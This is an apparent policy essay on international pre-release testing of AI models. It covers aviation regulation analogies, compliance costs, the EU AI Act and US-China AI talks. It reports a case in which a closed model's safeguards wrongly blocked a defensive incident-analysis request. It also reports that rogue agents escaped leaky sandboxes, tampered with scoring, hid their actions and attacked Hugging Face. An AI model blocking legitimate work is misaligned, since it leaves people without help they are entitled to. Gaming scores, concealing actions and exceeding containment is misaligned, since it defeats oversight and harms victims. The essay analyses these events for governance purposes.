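The rest of the Boeing 737 MAX case fits the calculation less well. Before the crashes, Brazil's regulator made its own assessment of pilot training and listed the flight-control software MCAS among the changes that pilots had to learn about, while the FAA let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual. The Brazilian assessment caught something the FAA had let pass, but it doesn't seem to have revealed that one faulty sensor could be fatal. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Regulators who rely on the same manufacturer's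 account can miss the same problem even if they use different methods. Similarly, two AI institutes that receive the same early, weaker version of a model will both underestimate the model.

Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights on the Boeing 737 MAX until January 2023, two years after Europe had cleared it. China's relations with the United States were bad throughout, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the delay reflected safety concerns or was a bargaining tactic. A government that keeps the right to run its own safety tests can also use them as a trade barrier.

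### Large companies and slower releases

Testing has fixed costs that weigh more heavily on small developers than on large ones, and under a common regime small developers could not avoid them by selling in another market. If preparing for a test costs $1 million, that is 5% of a $20 million revenue but 0.005% of a $20 billion one. Tests also delay useful products. Koonin stresses this drawback because restraint in AI means giving up advances such as better cancer diagnosis and weather forecasts, and he expects the many people who would benefit to oppose restraint. Sexton favours compulsory testing but admits that developers release models every few months, while the American drug regulator can take years to approve a drug.

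The concern about the cost of testing for small companies is also partly an argument for coordination. Without a common test, companies may face several national ones, and ten tests at $1 million each would cost a company with $20 million in revenue half of that revenue. Such a company would gain the most from an agreement between countries to recognize each other's tests. A testing regime can also exempt models well below the frontier.

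Koonin's argument about delay concerns limits on developing AI at all, and a 30-day test is a much smaller restriction. Still, if competitors overtake a model after six months, 30 days is about a sixth of its time in the lead, which could sometimes matter a lot. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July break-in with an American closed model, the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. The company used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. If a testing regime had kept GLM-5.2 off the market, it would have hurt Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in.

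Just Security also suggests that some American officials may be using safety as a cover for protectionism when they talk of restricting Chinese open models but not American ones. It calls for every capable model to face the same tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. A common pass mark would make favouritism easier to detect, as long as the favoured companies had not written the test.

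### Whether existing law is enough

Virkkunen claims that the AI Act is sufficient for rogue systems because it already makes developers assess and control the risks of their most capable models, before and after release, and because it applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. She also supports working with other countries. Cakirtekin (2026), in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*, reports that in August she called for international cooperation and said that companies abroad take EU rules into account, so Europe helps to set the standard. She told TVN24 that countries which now refuse to regulate AI would soon change their minds, because without limits there could be very serious incidents.

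Other countries might copy European law and arrive at a common approach without a treaty. The EU AI Act is in force and provides for fines, while none of the proposed international bodies has been set up yet.

The Hugging Face case, the worst incident of the summer, is the best evidence against her view. A prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the damage, and lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such a model. European law also cannot make a company provide a model that the US government has told it to withhold. The act may still be enough for products on sale in Europe.

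### Whether the incidents were engineering failures

Yann LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Forlini (2026) adds in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also holds OpenAI's management responsible. If bad containment caused the incidents and competent engineers can fix it, a new international system seems like the wrong solution.

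LeCun's claim about obedience is doubtful. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, outside investigators found that some of the tasks were practically impossible as set, and that agents tried to interfere with the scoring and hide some of what they had done. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the model knew it shouldn't attack Hugging Face, according to the Greek site Enikos' summary of a New York Times essay. LeCun could answer that a system told to get a high score was doing just that. His point about the sandboxes is stronger, and many of the scientists who want an international body agree with it.

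But rules can help to stop preventable failures. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, shares much of LeCun's diagnosis but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she blames the organisation that built the agents and failed to contain them. She therefore wants duties to test before deployment and to report incidents, as well as liability for foreseeable harm.

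*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives they were worried about poor monitoring of models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. If that account is right, some OpenAI employees saw the engineering problem, but the company had a commercial reason not to stop and fix it.

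None of this requires an international regime, since a California or federal rule on containment would have covered the same computers. The case for international coordination depends on whether developers in other countries face the same temptation, which seems likely, and whether their governments would act without an agreement.

### Two rival states

Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. A testing treaty between the two governments can't work if they distrust each other too much to allow checks, and it isn't needed if each is worried enough to test its own models anyway. Koonin, like McBride and Thierer, mostly argues that a treaty can't work. Koonin thinks states keep agreements when doing so is easy and break them when it isn't, and that democracies would comply visibly while authoritarian states did as they liked. McBride and Thierer conclude that the United States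 should talk to other countries about safety but would be foolish to bind itself.

Without a treaty, two governments that both want more testing could still do too little of it, because each might be willing to test only if the other did. Suppose the best American model is three months ahead of the best Chinese one, and thorough testing delays a release by a month. If only the Americans test, their lead shrinks to two months, but it stays at three if both countries test.

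The stronger objection is that coordination would be unworkable, but this applies less to testing than to limits on training. Americans can already test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but Chinese testers can't do the same with closed American models, so a bargain would have to offer them something, perhaps test results. Koonin favours agreements on narrow subjects where checking is easier and the technology has few benefits, such as AI that designs biological weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. His example is the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences, which works because the sequences pass through companies that can check them. In a paper Koonin mentions, the historian Niall Ferguson takes the opposite view and wants a quick US-China détente built on AI arms control.

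#### What the two governments say they agreed

The United States and China had tried to coordinate on AI before. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

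A new round began in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman as saying that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations. Xi then visited the White House, and each government published its own account. They again published separate accounts after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

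| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November; a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans always involved in military decisions that AI makes; "joint guardrails" | Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

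The September texts, set out together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The leaders differed more in tone. The same article reports that Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, whereas Xi spoke of a responsibility to manage it. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

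Testing came up most directly in a speech by Bessent before the Shenzhen meeting. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That would mean sharing methods without a common test or verdict. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

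The reports from Shenzhen are about military decisions and safety in general. Bessent announced on television the next day the understanding about human involvement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke of human control without limiting it to the military. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Trump as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". None of these accounts mentions pre-release testing, so it is unclear whether officials took up Bessent's idea. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how even the military understanding would work.

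The US and China continued to compete around the time of the talks. Three days before Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the interview announcing the understanding, Bessent also called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Even so, the channel and the dialogue go further than the sceptics' argument would predict. But they require little of either country, and Koonin expects states to honour agreements of that kind. A duty to delay a release would test his theory better because it would demand more of them.

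#### Chinese proposals for comparable tests

The November report from the World Internet Conference is much more specific about testing than either government has been. It notes that the same model can get different verdicts under different risk categories, benchmarks and attack exercises. It proposes that countries first agree on how to classify risks, describe test conditions and present results, then develop benchmarks together and run joint attacks on models under controlled conditions. Only after that would they "gradually explore" recognising each other's results.

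The report recommends that testers describe a model's harmful abilities separately from the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place, because the two are often confused. Readers could then see how the remaining risk differs between a closed model and an open one of equal ability. The report also suggests ways to verify that developers keep their promises, including checks built into hardware and audits that protect private data.

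The report's two leaders are Zeng Yi, who works at Renmin University and a Beijing safety institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed, which suggests that comparable testing has some support in Chinese industry, though contributors may not agree with all of it. The report doesn't represent the Chinese government's position or cover military uses.

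The Network, which does not include China, has already begun work similar to most of these steps. Just Security goes further and proposes inviting China to help build a neutral technical agency whose assessments all governments would accept. China already screens foreign models, so it would have little basis for objecting in principle to a test as a condition of entry, though the two governments would still disagree about the test's content.

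China is also building its own institutions. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Brookings sees this as part of a Chinese ambition to create an alternative structure for governing AI. If that organisation and the Network each develop their own test methods, the world could end up with two separate approaches to testing. A modest way to prevent this would be for one institute from each side to run the same harmless test on the same open-weight model and publish its results. Neither government would have to reveal a secret or delay a release.
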